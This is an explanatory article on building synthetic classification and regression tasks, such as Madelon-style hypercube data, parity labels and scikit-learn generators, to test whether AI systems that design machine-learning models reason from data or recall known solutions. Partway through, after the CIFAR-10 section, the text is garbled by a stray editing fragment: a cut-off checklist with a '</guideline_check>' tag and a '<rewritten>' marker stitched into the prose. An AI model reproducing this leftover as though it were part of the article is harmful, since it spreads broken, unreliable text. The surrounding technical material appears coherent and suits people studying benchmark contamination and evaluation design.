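# Synthetic datasets for telling an AI system's reasoning from its recall of known solutions

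## Why a good design does not show that the system reasoned

A synthetic dataset is generated by a program rather than collected from the world. Researchers can use such datasets to test AI systems that do machine learning. The tester generates data with a structure that they know but no published text describes, asks the AI system to design a model for it, and checks whether the design fits the structure. The purpose is to find out whether the system worked out a good design from the data or remembered what other people used on a similar problem.

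The systems are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text and code, and they can run what they write on a computer. Such a system receives a dataset and a goal, such as labeling as many images correctly as possible. It proposes a model, trains it, checks the score and revises. In this design task, the system chooses or writes a model, an architecture (the arrangement of a neural network's parts) or a training recipe, and is scored on how well the result performs.

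Attempts to automate these choices predate language models. *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes automated machine learning, or AutoML, as aiming to make the design choices of a machine-learning pipeline with as little human help as possible. One branch, hyperparameter optimisation, selects training settings such as the learning rate. Another, neural architecture search, selects the architecture. It needs a search space (the architectures it may consider), a strategy for searching that space, and a way to estimate, with little computation, how good a candidate is. NAS-Bench-201, a common test bed, has a deliberately small space, and the results for every architecture in it are public. Each architecture assigns one of five operations to each of six connections, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possibilities.

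A conventional search algorithm is not trained on published work and learns about the task only from the scores it receives, but the people who defined its search space built much of their own knowledge into it. The choice of space can greatly affect the result. Hu and colleagues report that DARTS, a well-known search method, reaches 97.24% accuracy on a standard image dataset in its original space but only 39.77% on the same dataset in the NAS-Bench-201 space.

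Language models, by contrast, already have knowledge from the research literature, as Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*. The models can also write architectures that nobody listed beforehand. In the paper's system, AgentNAS, a planning agent proposes up to eight architectures at a time, a second agent writes the code, and each candidate trains for 30% of its planned duration. The planner reads the ranking of the candidates, summarises what worked and proposes again, for at most 160 trials. A conventional search then tries alternatives for parts of the winner. AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks.

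Other agents enter whole competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) collected 75 of these contests in *MLE-bench*, and their best system earned a medal in 16.9% of them. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured a medal rate of 55.7% on 14 of the contests with a single agent working for 24 hours. The two figures cover different sets of contests, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress, but such systems clearly produce good designs.

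### An answer that needs no data

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A language model asked for a classifier can answer "a residual network" without looking at any of the images. A residual network is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. Many papers and tutorials use this architecture with this dataset. The answer is good, and the resulting network will score well, but the score does not show whether the system could have chosen it without those papers and tutorials.

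Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, call CIFAR-10 a "canonical benchmark" for automated design, and their experiment shows that a language model can get better at designing networks for this dataset without seeing any of its images. The model writes networks from a prompt that names the dataset and states the input and output shapes, the permitted operations and a limit of 500,000 parameters. The researchers train each network for one pass over the data, keep the ones that do well and differ enough from earlier code, and train the language model further on those. Over 22 such cycles, the networks' average accuracy after one pass rose from 28.1% to a peak of 51.0%.

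text's source and has been removed.
- Ending: The last sentence states a fact about the template and is not a punchy line.
- Meaning: The definition of continual learning, the number of runs and both parts of the template are preserved.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
There is also evidence that language models return to the same few designs. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes the architectures that models propose as often biased toward a narrow set of patterns from the training data. In *ResearchGym* (2026), more than 20 runs on continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without losing the old ones) produced one template under different names. It combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty on changes to important weights.

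Systems that propose a familiar template may not be merely recalling it, since the template may be right for the task. When Jeong and colleagues gave three language models the Darcy Flow task, which concerns fluid moving through porous material, all three proposed a Fourier neural operator, an architecture developed for equations of this type. The choice worked very well, and one of the resulting networks had a relative error of 0.005, compared with 0.008 for the expert design. On a well-studied task, the remembered answer is usually the correct one, so we would expect a correct answer whether the system recalled it or reasoned its way to it.

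The difference matters most for judging whether AI can do AI research. Chan and colleagues offered their benchmark partly as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which cover systems that could speed up AI development. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI already automates significant parts of this work, but that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. A system that only recalls good designs is still valuable, since much engineering consists of applying known methods, but there is no particular reason to expect its designs to be right for a kind of data that nobody has studied. A system that fits its designs to evidence could continue where the literature stops. Either system could win medals in old competitions,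 but forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend on something closer to the second.

### Three things a system may recall

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) defines contamination as the inclusion of test data in training, which inflates the model's score. This definition is too narrow for design tasks, because a system can benefit from at least three things.

The system may recall the data. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 could continue a famous Kaggle table from its first few rows. A system that had memorized the test labels would not need a model to predict them.

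The system may have recalled a winning solution or a published score. *AgentGA* (2026) lists material from public Kaggle contests that models may have seen: task descriptions, discussions of data leaks, recipes for preparing the input columns, and complete solution code. Similarly, a system that remembered the public results of NAS-Bench-201 could name the best of the 15,625 architectures without searching.

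Researchers can detect copied code by comparing programs. Brilliantov and colleagues compared their agent's programs with 1,350 real solutions, 924,750 pairs in all, and none crossed their threshold for suspicion. But a system can also reuse a remembered strategy in newly written code, which Chan and colleagues concede is difficult to detect. Brilliantov and colleagues add a behavioural argument: if the solutions came from memory, a model that answers in one go should do about as well as an agent that can run code, but it does much worse. This argument seems weaker than the code comparison, because a remembered plan still needs debugging and tuning, and access to a computer helps with both. In one of their own examples, a contest to identify individual whales from photographs, the agent settled on its two-stage pipeline within the first 17 of 80 checkpoints and from then on only replaced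 or adjusted components. The agent may have shown sound early judgement or remembered a solution, and the log is consistent with both.

Finally, a system may recall general knowledge about which designs suit which data, such as convolutional networks for photographs and ensembles of decision trees for tables. Human engineers rely on the same knowledge, which is not specific to any one test.

Generated data prevents a system from recalling the data or the answer. The rows did not exist until the tester ran the generator (the program that produces them from chosen settings and a random seed), and nobody has published a winning solution or a score for them. The system can still recall general know-how. It may think of decision trees for a freshly generated table, for example, because they usually suit tables. Know-how is arguably a skill itself, but a tester who wants to test for more than that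 can choose data on which the usual choice leads to a poor design.

### A definition in terms of behaviour

Recall means producing a design because the training text associates it with this task or with tasks that look like it. Reasoning, in the sense that these tests can measure, means using evidence available during the task to change the design in the right direction when the structure of the data changes. The evidence may come from inspecting the data or from the scores of trial runs. The direction matters because a system that picked designs at random would also change them constantly. A single design therefore cannot show that the system reasoned. Showing this requires at least two tasks and, as a point of reference, the system's default design, which it proposes before it receives any data or feedback.

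This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open what process produced it. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) made the same choice in *AInstein*, a study of whether language models can solve AI research problems from memory alone. They reasoned that probing a model's internals can reveal what knowledge it encodes, but not whether it can use that knowledge to solve a whole problem. The system's own explanations are also unreliable evidence of how it reached a design. Training text is full of justifications for residual networks, so a model can supply a fluent one for a choice it made without reasoning.

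Trial and error satisfies the definition given enough trials, so a tester needs to know how well random search does with the same number of trials.

A solution that differs from the known one does not show that the system reasoned. Mishra and colleagues' models produced adequate solutions to over 70% of research problems and matched the published approach in fewer than 19%, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine problem-solving. But a model that misses the published method may have recalled another published method. Distance from human work also does not show that a design suits the data. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared agents' solutions to ten Kaggle contests with between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks per contest. The agents' solutions differed more from these notebooks than medal-winning humans' solutions did, and scored lower.

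### How the test works

Here *s* is everything the system is told about a task, and *θ* is the structure of the data, which the tester sets and does not disclose. A design that comes from recalling the task depends only on *s*, while a reasoned design also depends on *θ*, through what the system finds in the data. The tester therefore keeps *s* fixed and changes *θ* so that the best design changes too.

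Suppose two versions of a task share the description "32 × 32 grids of numbers, two classes". In version A, the class depends on whether a certain small pattern occurs anywhere in the grid. A convolutional network suits this well because it looks for the same pattern at every position. In version B, the class depends on which of two particular cells, far apart, holds the larger number. A convolutional network that averages over positions before it decides discards most of the information it needs, while a small fully connected network can learn the rule easily because it gives every cell its own weight. A system that simply recalls that convolutional networks suit grids will submit one for both versions and be right only for version A. If a system submits the suitable design for each version, the shared description cannot explain why its designs differ.

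A system could still get one such pair right by luck. If the tester tosses a coin to choose the version for each task, a system that ignores the data will be right half the time on average, whatever its default design. Its chance of being right on all ten tasks, if they are independent, is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

A good design can show that the system reasoned only if the data is new, since otherwise the system might have retrieved the answer. The tester must also know the data's structure to say which design is right; with real-world data, one usually knows only the best score anyone has reached so far. Finally, the right design must depend on that structure, since otherwise a system could pass with a default that suits every version, without examining the data.

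### What the alternatives cost

Besides generating data, a tester can guard against recall by keeping a test set private. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a demanding version of this. A team centred at Princeton obtained the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and had agents work on them for six days, with thousands of dollars of computing credit. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Neither agent could have read the answer, but the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and got only two cases. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach.

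Keeping test questions secret also gives less protection if they resemble public ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen.

Another option is to use data newer than the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Mishra and colleagues did this by taking their problems from recent conference papers. Such data has to be replaced as models with later cutoffs appear. It may also differ from older data in ways unrelated to memory, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Tells*. A partial remedy is to include models that were not pretrained on text. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with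 Pure LLMs* (2025) had a language model with a cutoff of September 2022 sort scientific papers by subject, first from a well-known public dataset and then from a similar collection of 2023 papers. A graph network without such pretraining fell from 69.9% to 65.3% on the newer papers. The language model, in its simplest setting, rose from 55.2% to 57.7%, which suggests that it was not relying on memorised labels. In design tasks, new data still does not rule out recall, because a photograph collection assembled this year calls for much the same networks as one from ten years ago, and a remembered design will do well on it.

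Researchers can also search a model's training text if its owner has released it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the later-stage training data for the open model Olmo 3 and a 1% sample of the rest. Preparing these 260 gigabytes for the search took about two days on eight high-end processors. They found items equivalent in content to every problem in one programming benchmark and to 76% of those in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

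Commercial developers mostly do not release their training text, so outsiders have to infer its contents from a model's answers. The method of Lau and colleagues distinguishes collections that were in the training text from those that were not, and it does this well on 11 open models (0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory. Even a complete search of the training text would show only whether it contained a particular dataset or solution, and could not isolate know-how, which is spread over the whole literature.

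Generated data avoids these expenses, but the tester has to show that the generator makes a fair test. There is little agreed guidance on how to do this. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed tests that renew their own questions and found no standard criteria for judging them.

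## Generating a classification task with known informative and noise features

The standard method for generating such a task is older than language models. Isabelle Guyon, a machine-learning researcher, developed it for a feature selection contest at the NIPS conference in 2003, and scikit-learn, a free Python machine-learning library, now offers a version that takes one line of code. In a table of data, each row is an example and each column is a feature, a measured property of the example. A model has to predict each row's label, the class it belongs to. Some features help with this and others do not, and with real data nobody knows for certain which ones help.

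*Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, describes the five datasets on which 78 research groups competed. Four used real data (cancer tests, handwritten digits, news text and drug candidates), and the organisers added random features to them, so they knew that at least some features were useless. The fifth, Madelon, is entirely artificial, and the organisers built it to pose the problem of choosing a set of features when no feature is informative by itself.

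### How Guyon built Madelon

*Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* (Guyon, 2003) gives the steps and the program for generating Madelon. The data are built on a hypercube, which extends the square and the cube to more dimensions. Madelon's hypercube has five dimensions, one for each informative feature (a feature that helps to predict the label). Each coordinate of a corner is either +2 or −2, so there are 2⁵ = 32 corners. The program puts a cluster of 250 points at each corner and randomly assigns 16 clusters to each class.

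To make a cluster, the program draws values for the five informative features from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies them by a matrix of random numbers between −1 and 1, which makes the features correlated. Each cluster gets its own matrix, which gives it its own shape. The program then moves the cluster to its corner. A setting called class separation controls how far the corners lie from zero, and therefore how much neighbouring clusters overlap.

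The table has 495 further columns. Five are redundant features, each a randomly weighted sum of the informative ones. Ten are repeated features, copies of columns that the program picks at random from the first ten. The last 480 are noise features, which the program draws without regard to the label. The program then redraws a few of the labels at random, shifts and rescales every column by random amounts, shuffles the rows and columns, and slightly perturbs every value.

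Many descriptions of Madelon count the columns differently, which matters to anyone trying to rebuild the dataset from them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Madelon* (2008) page, from which most people download the data, lists 5 informative features, 15 linear combinations of them and 480 useless features. The total is right, but only 5 of the 15 are new combinations. The other 10 are copies, which are technically linear combinations too. Guyon's *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* gives the same breakdown as her program: 5 useful, 5 redundant, 10 repeated and 480 useless.

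Madelon is hard for simple methods. The two classes overlap completely in a plot of any two useful or redundant features. In Guyon's trial, a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, got 41% of the test rows wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new row the majority label of the three most similar training rows, got only 10% wrong, but Guyon had specified which five features to use. All the best-ranking groups in the contest classified Madelon with a Gaussian kernel, a method that also relies on the training rows closest to the new one.

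An error of 41% is still better than guessing, probably because randomly assigning 32 corners to two classes rarely splits them evenly along every axis. Individual features therefore carry a little information. A tester who needs individual features to carry none would need a different rule for the label, such as the parity rule below.

### The version in scikit-learn

Madelon would make a poor test of a language model because its description, its data and many solutions have been public for two decades. The method used to generate it can still produce new tables, and scikit-learn's *make_classification* does this with an adaptation of Guyon's program. Its settings correspond to hers as follows.

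| What it controls | Name in scikit-learn | Default | Madelon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative features | n_informative | 2 | 5 |
| Redundant features | n_redundant | 2 | 5 |
| Repeated features | n_repeated | 0 | 10 |
| Noise features | the remainder of n_features | 16 | 480 |
| Clusters in each class | n_clusters_per_class | 2 | 16 |
| Distance of the corners from zero, per feature | class_sep | 1 | 2 |
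| Share of labels that the program redraws | flip_y | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The number of clusters cannot exceed the number of corners, so two classes of 16 clusters need at least five informative features. Unlike Guyon's program, scikit-learn leaves out the final perturbation, so a repeated feature is an exact copy, and it shifts and rescales the columns randomly only on request. It also has an option to place the clusters on an irregular shape. With that option, the code shrinks the distances by random factors, one for each cluster and one for each feature. A feature with a factor close to zero is almost useless for predicting the class, although the program still labels it informative.

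Neither program reports the Bayes rate, the accuracy of the best possible rule on data from the generator. Without it, a tester cannot tell whether a score of 84% is poor or close to the best achievable. For simple generators, a short calculation gives the Bayes rate.

### A task with a known ceiling

Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Five informative features are independent given *y*, each with mean 0.5 × *y* and variance 1. Fifteen noise features each have mean 0 and variance 1 regardless of the label. A few lines of code can generate this dataset.

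The best rule compares how likely a row is under each label. For one informative feature with value *x*, the normal density is proportional to exp(−(*x* − 0.5)²/2) if the label is +1 and to exp(−(*x* + 0.5)²/2) if it is −1. The logarithm of the ratio is

[(*x* + 0.5)² − (*x* − 0.5)²] / 2 = *x*.

The features are independent once the label is fixed, so the logarithms of their densities add. The noise features have the same density under both labels, so they cancel. Since the two labels are equally common, the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1 is the sum of the five informative features, *S* = *x*₁ + … + *x*₅. The best rule therefore predicts +1 when *S* is positive and −1 when it is negative. If *S* is 1, for example, the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

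To find how often the rule is right, take a row with the label +1. Each of the five features has mean 0.5 and variance 1, so *S* has mean 2.5 and variance 5. The rule is right when *S* exceeds zero, and the probability of this is

Φ(2.5/√5) = Φ(0.5 × √5) = Φ(1.118) ≈ 0.868,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Rows with the label −1 give the same figure by symmetry. The Bayes rate is 86.8%.

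Now suppose that the generator reverses 5% of the labels at random. The rule agrees with the recorded label if it is right about the original one and the generator left it alone, or if it is wrong and the generator reversed it:

0.95 × 0.868 + 0.05 × 0.132 ≈ 0.831.

No other rule does better, because the noise doesn't change the best guess for any row. If the original label is +1 with probability *p*, the recorded label is +1 with probability 0.05 + 0.9*p*, which is above one half exactly when *p* is. The ceiling falls to 83.1% if the test labels are noisy too. If a tester adds noise only to the training labels and scores against the original labels, the ceiling stays at 86.8% but becomes harder to reach.

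With *k* informative features of mean *m* × *y*, the same argument gives a ceiling of Φ(*m*√*k*), so the tester can choose the ceiling in advance. By the same formula, a model that uses only four of the five features can reach at most 84.1% accuracy, and a model that uses only one can reach at most 69.1%.

### A label that no single feature predicts

In the Gaussian example, each informative feature is detectable on its own because its average differs between the classes. A parity label removes this difference. Let three features each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and let the label be their product. Adding 17 noise features of the same kind brings the table to 20 columns again. Without label noise, the Bayes rate is 100%.

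Knowing only two of the three features doesn't help predict the label, because with those two fixed, the label depends entirely on the third, which is a fair coin toss. A search through single features and pairs therefore finds only chance patterns.

A fitted linear model also stays near 50% accuracy. Linear and logistic regression both start from the correlation between each feature and the label, which is zero for every feature here. With unlimited data, both methods would give every feature a weight of zero, so the weights fitted on a finite sample reflect only chance.

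A linear rule can, however, beat 50% on this task. One such rule predicts the opposite of the majority sign among the three features. It fails only when all three signs agree, so it is right for six of the eight possible combinations, or 75%. Ordinary training does not lead to this rule, but because it exists, a linear model that scored 75% would not prove that the generator is faulty.

Decision trees, which sort rows by a series of yes-or-no questions, also have trouble with parity. A tree can represent parity exactly with eight final branches, but the usual algorithms choose one question at a time, and no first question improves the prediction, so they start with a more or less arbitrary feature. A system that suspects an interaction could instead compute the product of every set of three features, which gives 1,140 products for 20 features. One product equals the label, and with 200 training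 rows the others typically have correlations of about 0.07 with the label, so the right one is easy to see. A neural network can also learn the rule if it has enough rows.

The Gaussian and parity tasks could both be described as "20 numerical features, two classes", even though they call for different designs. To make the tables look alike too, the tester can draw the parity features from a normal distribution and still use the sign of the product. The argument about single features and pairs still holds.

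scikit-learn includes a further label rule that suits the same kind of table. It draws ten standard normal features and sets the label to +1 if the sum of their squares exceeds 9.34, which splits the rows about evenly. The label depends on how large the features are and not on their signs. A linear model again has nothing to work with, but a linear model that receives the squares of the features solves the task.

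### How the settings change the best design

The label rule makes the largest difference, but the other settings also matter. The number of clusters per class controls how complicated the boundary between the classes is. With one cluster per class, a straight or gently curved boundary is usually adequate, and a linear model does well. Madelon has 16 clusters per class, and the classes alternate from corner to corner, so a model has to treat each neighbourhood separately and needs enough rows in each. Madelon's 2,000 training rows give about 62 per cluster.

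Noise features favour designs that select or ignore columns, though the effect depends on the number of rows. Consider a simple linear model for the Gaussian task, which weights each feature by the average of feature times label over the training rows. With *n* rows and *d* features in total, the sampling error in the weights brings its expected accuracy down to about

Φ(1.25 / √(1.25 + *d*/*n*)).

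With 100 rows and 20 features, accuracy without feature selection is 85.0%. A model that used only the five informative features would reach about 86.4%, so selection gains little. With 500 features, accuracy without selection falls to 69%, and selection becomes the most important part of the design. Increasing the rows to 2,000 while keeping 500 features brings accuracy back to 84.6%. Adding noise features and rows together may therefore not change the task in any important way.

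Noise features harm nearest-neighbour methods more, because every column contributes to the distance between two rows. In a table with five informative features at Madelon's separation and 480 noise features of unit variance, the noise adds about 960 to the squared distance between any two rows, with a standard deviation of about 62. Moving to a neighbouring corner of the hypercube, where the label may be different, adds only 16.

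A design can be good without removing the noise features. The contest's winning entry used 80% of the features on average over the five datasets, and almost half of those were useless. Its error was 6.8%, against 8.2% for an entry by one of the same researchers that used less than 5% of the features. The winners' neural networks could learn during training how much weight to give each feature. Guyon and colleagues concluded that eliminating meaningless features is not critical to good performance. Noise features will still separate careless designs from careful ones. But a tester who looks for an explicit selection step in the code will misjudge some systems, because a careful design need not contain one.

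Label noise lowers the accuracy of classifiers that fit each training row exactly. Suppose the clusters are so far apart that the original labels are perfectly predictable, and the generator reverses 10% of them. The highest expected accuracy is then 90%. A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest row is right when both labels are intact or both are reversed, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One that takes a vote among many neighbours gets close to 90%. The best choice of classifier therefore changes with the noise rate, even though the features stay the same.

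Redundant features add no information, but they can present existing information in a form that a simpler design can use. Guyon illustrates her program with a small two-feature version in which the classes sit at opposite pairs of corners of a square, and one of the redundant features separates them fairly well alone. The same happens with parity. A redundant feature equal to the sum of the three informative ones takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the corresponding labels are +1, −1, +1 and −1. A decision tree can then solve the task with three threshold tests on one column, so adding redundant features to make a parity task harder may make it much easier.

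### Estimating the Bayes rate by simulation

Most settings of Guyon's recipe have no simple formula for the highest achievable accuracy, because the clusters overlap irregularly. But the tester knows every distribution in the generator, so they can simulate the best classification rule directly.

This requires the position *c* and the matrix *A* of each cluster. scikit-learn can report which feature is which and what settings the user chose, but it does not return these two quantities, so the tester needs a modified copy of the function. The procedure is then:

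1. Generate a new row and keep only its informative features, *x*. Without the final perturbation, the redundant, repeated and noise features add nothing to what *x* reveals about the label.
2. For each cluster, compute the density of *x*. Before the program moved and stretched it, the point was *z* = (*x* − *c*)*A*⁻¹, so the density is proportional to exp(−|*z*|²/2) divided by the absolute value of the determinant of *A*.
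3. Add up the densities by class, weighting each cluster by its share of the rows. The class with the larger total is the best guess, and its share of the combined total is the probability that the guess is right.
4. Repeat this for many rows and average the probabilities. The average is the estimated Bayes rate.

With two classes, each probability lies between 0.5 and 1, so the standard deviation is at most 0.25. A million rows therefore give a standard error of at most 0.025 percentage points, far smaller than any difference between designs that a test could detect. Label noise doesn't require a separate simulation, because if a share ε of the labels is wrong, a ceiling of *a* becomes (1 − ε)*a* + ε(1 − *a*). Running the program on the Gaussian task first is a useful check, since it should return 86.8%.

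When the densities are too hard to compute, for instance because the generator passes the data through several steps that are hard to reverse, the tester can train a strong model with an unfair advantage, such as the list of informative features and far more rows than the AI system will get. Guyon's nearest-neighbour trial, which was of this kind, reached 90% on Madelon, so the Bayes rate there is at least about 90%. This figure is only a lower bound, so a tester who treats it as the maximum will understate the headroom, the distance between a reference score and the best achievable one.

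A trustworthy Bayes rate also helps to catch mistakes. If a system scores 90% on a large test set whose ceiling is 83.1%, either the calculation is wrong or the system had access to information it should not have had.

### Labels from random networks and invented equations

Hypercubes and parity rules are easy to analyse but look artificial. Labels can instead come from a neural network with random weights. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, use this approach in TabLens, a benchmark in which language models classify table rows directly from a prompt rather than design a model. The generator draws the features from a standard normal distribution, passes them through the network and labels each row by the sign of the output. The label is an exact function of the features, so the Bayes-optimal accuracy is 100%.

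There are seven levels of difficulty, with five datasets at each. The lowest has five features and no hidden layer, so the label is a linear function that a linear model can learn. The next has ten features and one hidden layer of ten units. The highest has 50 features and nine layers of 50 units. Because depth, width and the number of features all rise together, a fall in accuracy from one level to the next could be due to any of them. To test design choices, it would be better to fix the number of features and change only the network, which would keep the tables alike.

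The results also show how quickly such tasks become too hard for small samples. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the language model Qwen3-14B scored 0.75 at the lowest level, 0.58 at the next and 0.52 at the highest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the rows. TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, levelled off similarly. The labels were perfectly predictable in principle, but 16 rows were too few to learn the rule from.

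More surprisingly, Qwen3-14B scored 0.60 at the lowest level with no examples. The prompt gave neither feature names nor a description, so the model could not know which rows were positive. The scoring method probably explains this result. Grushina and colleagues replace every score s below 0.5 with 1 − s, so a model that orders the rows by an arbitrary rule scores above 0.5 on average. They interpret the decline from 0.60 as evidence of a threshold below which language models don't need labelled data. On this part of the benchmark, the scoring rule seems enough to explain the pattern, since an arbitrary ordering is more likely to match a simple linear label, forwards or backwards, than the output of a deep network.

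Generators can also imitate a scientific field. *SYNTHICS* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) produces data from invented equations that resemble those of physics. The task is regression, so the model predicts a number instead of a class. The program starts from 100 equations in Feynman's physics lectures, breaks each into a tree of operations, and counts which operations contain which others, and how often. It adds a constant to every count so that rare combinations can still occur, then builds new equations by drawing operations with the resulting probabilities.

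An invented equation may divide by zero or take the root of a negative number. The program therefore tries 1,000 random inputs, notes which give a finite result of reasonable size, and derives limits for each variable. It also looks for rules that link variables. For an equation that holds only when a speed *v* is below the speed of light *c*, it found that *v* must be less than 0.94*c*. It then draws the inputs from a random part of the permitted range, because a real experiment would cover only some conditions.

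To test whether the realism matters, Vepsäläinen used the physics-like data to choose among 20 settings of a standard regression method. On real Feynman equations that the generator had not seen, the chosen setting ranked 6th best on average, compared with 10th when the choice was based on random equations and 19th when it was based on pure noise. However, the chosen setting scored only 0.007 below the best one with the physics-like data and 0.009 below it with random equations, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. Several settings were almost equally good, so the better ranking had little practical effect. Random equations may be adequate for many tests.

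Resemblance to published physics is partly a drawback in a test of recall, because a short invented equation can coincide with a real law. Several laws of physics, for example, are just the product of two variables. The tester should compare new equations with known ones and discard the matches. The tester can also easily calculate the best possible score. If noise of variance σ² is added to an equation whose values have variance *V*, no model can explain more than *V*/(*V* + σ²) of the variation on average. With noise variance a quarter of *V*, this is 80%.

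### Mistakes that spoil the test

Turning off shuffling in make_classification can lead a tester to the wrong conclusion about an AI system. It makes the columns easy to keep track of because the informative features come first, followed by the redundant, repeated and noise features. But a system that keeps the first few columns by default would then appear to have found the structure. The rows also come out cluster by cluster, so if the tester uses the first 70% for training, whole clusters may appear only in the test set. It is safer to leave shuffling on and have the function return its list of feature types, an option since scikit-learn 1.7.

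Even after shuffling, a column's variance can reveal whether it is informative. At the default scale, noise features have variance 1, while informative ones usually have more. With Madelon's five informative features and its separation of 2, an informative feature has a variance of about 5.7 on average, so sorting the columns by variance finds it without using the labels. The difference is smaller in the Gaussian task, where informative features have variance 1.25 and noise features have variance 1. Giving every column the same variance removes this clue, although correlations between the informative features remain.

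scikit-learn's flip_y setting mislabels a smaller share of rows than its value suggests. The code in *_samples_generator.py* picks the given share of rows and draws a new label for each from all the classes. With two classes, about half of these rows receive the label they already had, so a flip_y of 0.05 makes only 2.5% of the labels wrong, and a tester who wants 5% must set it to 0.10. Guyon's program works the same way for two classes, so about 0.5% of Madelon's labels are wrong, not 1%. In the Gaussian task, a tester who mistook flip_y for the share of wrong labels would believe the ceiling to be 83.1% when it is 85.0%, and a good but ordinary design could appear to beat the best possible rule.

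A less visible problem arises when a two-class task uses every corner of the hypercube. One informative feature is then centred on a negative value in every cluster of one class and on a positive value in every cluster of the other. In the code as it stood in March 2026, the function that picks the corners, in scikit-learn's *_random.pyx*, returns them in random order if the task needs only some of them, but in binary counting order (000, 001, 010, 011 and so on) if it needs them all. Successive clusters alternate between the two classes, so in counting order the last digit matches the class.

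This happens with both the default settings and Madelon's. With Madelon's settings, the single feature should classify about 94% of the rows correctly before label noise, although Guyon designed the original so that five features were necessary. A tester could mistake such a table for a hard non-linear task and credit a system with insight when it had only found one good column. Guyon's own program shuffles the corners. In scikit-learn, using one more informative feature than the clusters require is enough to avoid the problem, and checking how well each column alone predicts the label would reveal it.

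Redundant features make it unclear which columns a system should select. If five redundant features are random combinations of five informative ones, they almost certainly contain the same information. A system that selected only the redundant five would lose no information, but it would score zero on a count of informative features found. The contest's organisers avoided this by counting the useless features each entry selected, since only those are clearly wrong. A tester can do the same, or leave out redundant and repeated features when the choice of columns is scored.

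Finally, the task may be so easy that every design scores near the maximum. If the informative features in the Gaussian task have mean 1 × *y* instead of 0.5 × *y*, the Bayes rate rises to 98.7%. With 100 training rows, the simple linear model reaches about 98.6% using all 20 features and 98.7% using only the right five, so the tester can't tell from the score whether the system noticed which features mattered. A task that is too hard has the same defect because every design stays near chance, as happens at the higher levels of TabLens. Before giving a task to an AI system, the tester should train a few different designs on it and keep the task only if their scores clearly differ.

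## Building tasks on which the familiar architecture is the wrong choice

Newly generated data does not separate recall from reasoning if the usual design also works well on it. For tables, the usual design is boosted decision trees, a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

A submission helps distinguish reasoning from recall only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. If a recalling system submits trees 95% of the time and a reasoning system 90% of the time, a submission of trees is only weak evidence of recall. Now suppose that trees do badly on the dataset, and that a reasoning system finds the suitable design 90% of the time but a recalling system only 5%. A single correct submission then favours reasoning by 18 to 1. The percentages are invented, but they show why the tester should look for data on which the usual choice fails.

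### Recording the default

The tester first needs to find the system's default design by giving the system the exact description it will receive in the test, without the data, and asking for a complete design. The tester should repeat the request many times, because a language model's answers vary. A design that the system proposes one time in ten has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 requests, and a 4% chance in 30. Each request should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

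The system's default architecture depends a good deal on how the task is worded. "64 numeric columns" will probably lead it to choose tree-based models, while "sequences of 64 readings" points towards a convolutional network or a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in which every position can use information from every other. Defaults may also differ between AI systems, so the tester has to repeat the exercise for each one.

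The tester next needs to find a structure for the data that the default architecture handles poorly and another design handles well, for a reason the tester can state. The tester should also tune the default with reasonable care before concluding that it fails, since tree models with poor settings may do badly on a table they could otherwise handle.

The tester should be able to recognise the suitable design in whatever code the system writes. The names in the code are a poor guide, but the trained model's behaviour helps. If a model's prediction stays the same when the tester reorders the points in a row, the model treats them as an unordered set.

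### Four tasks in tables of the same shape

Each of the following four tasks has 500 training rows, 64 numeric columns and two equally common classes. The tester rescales every column to mean 0 and variance 1, and the description gives only the size of the table.

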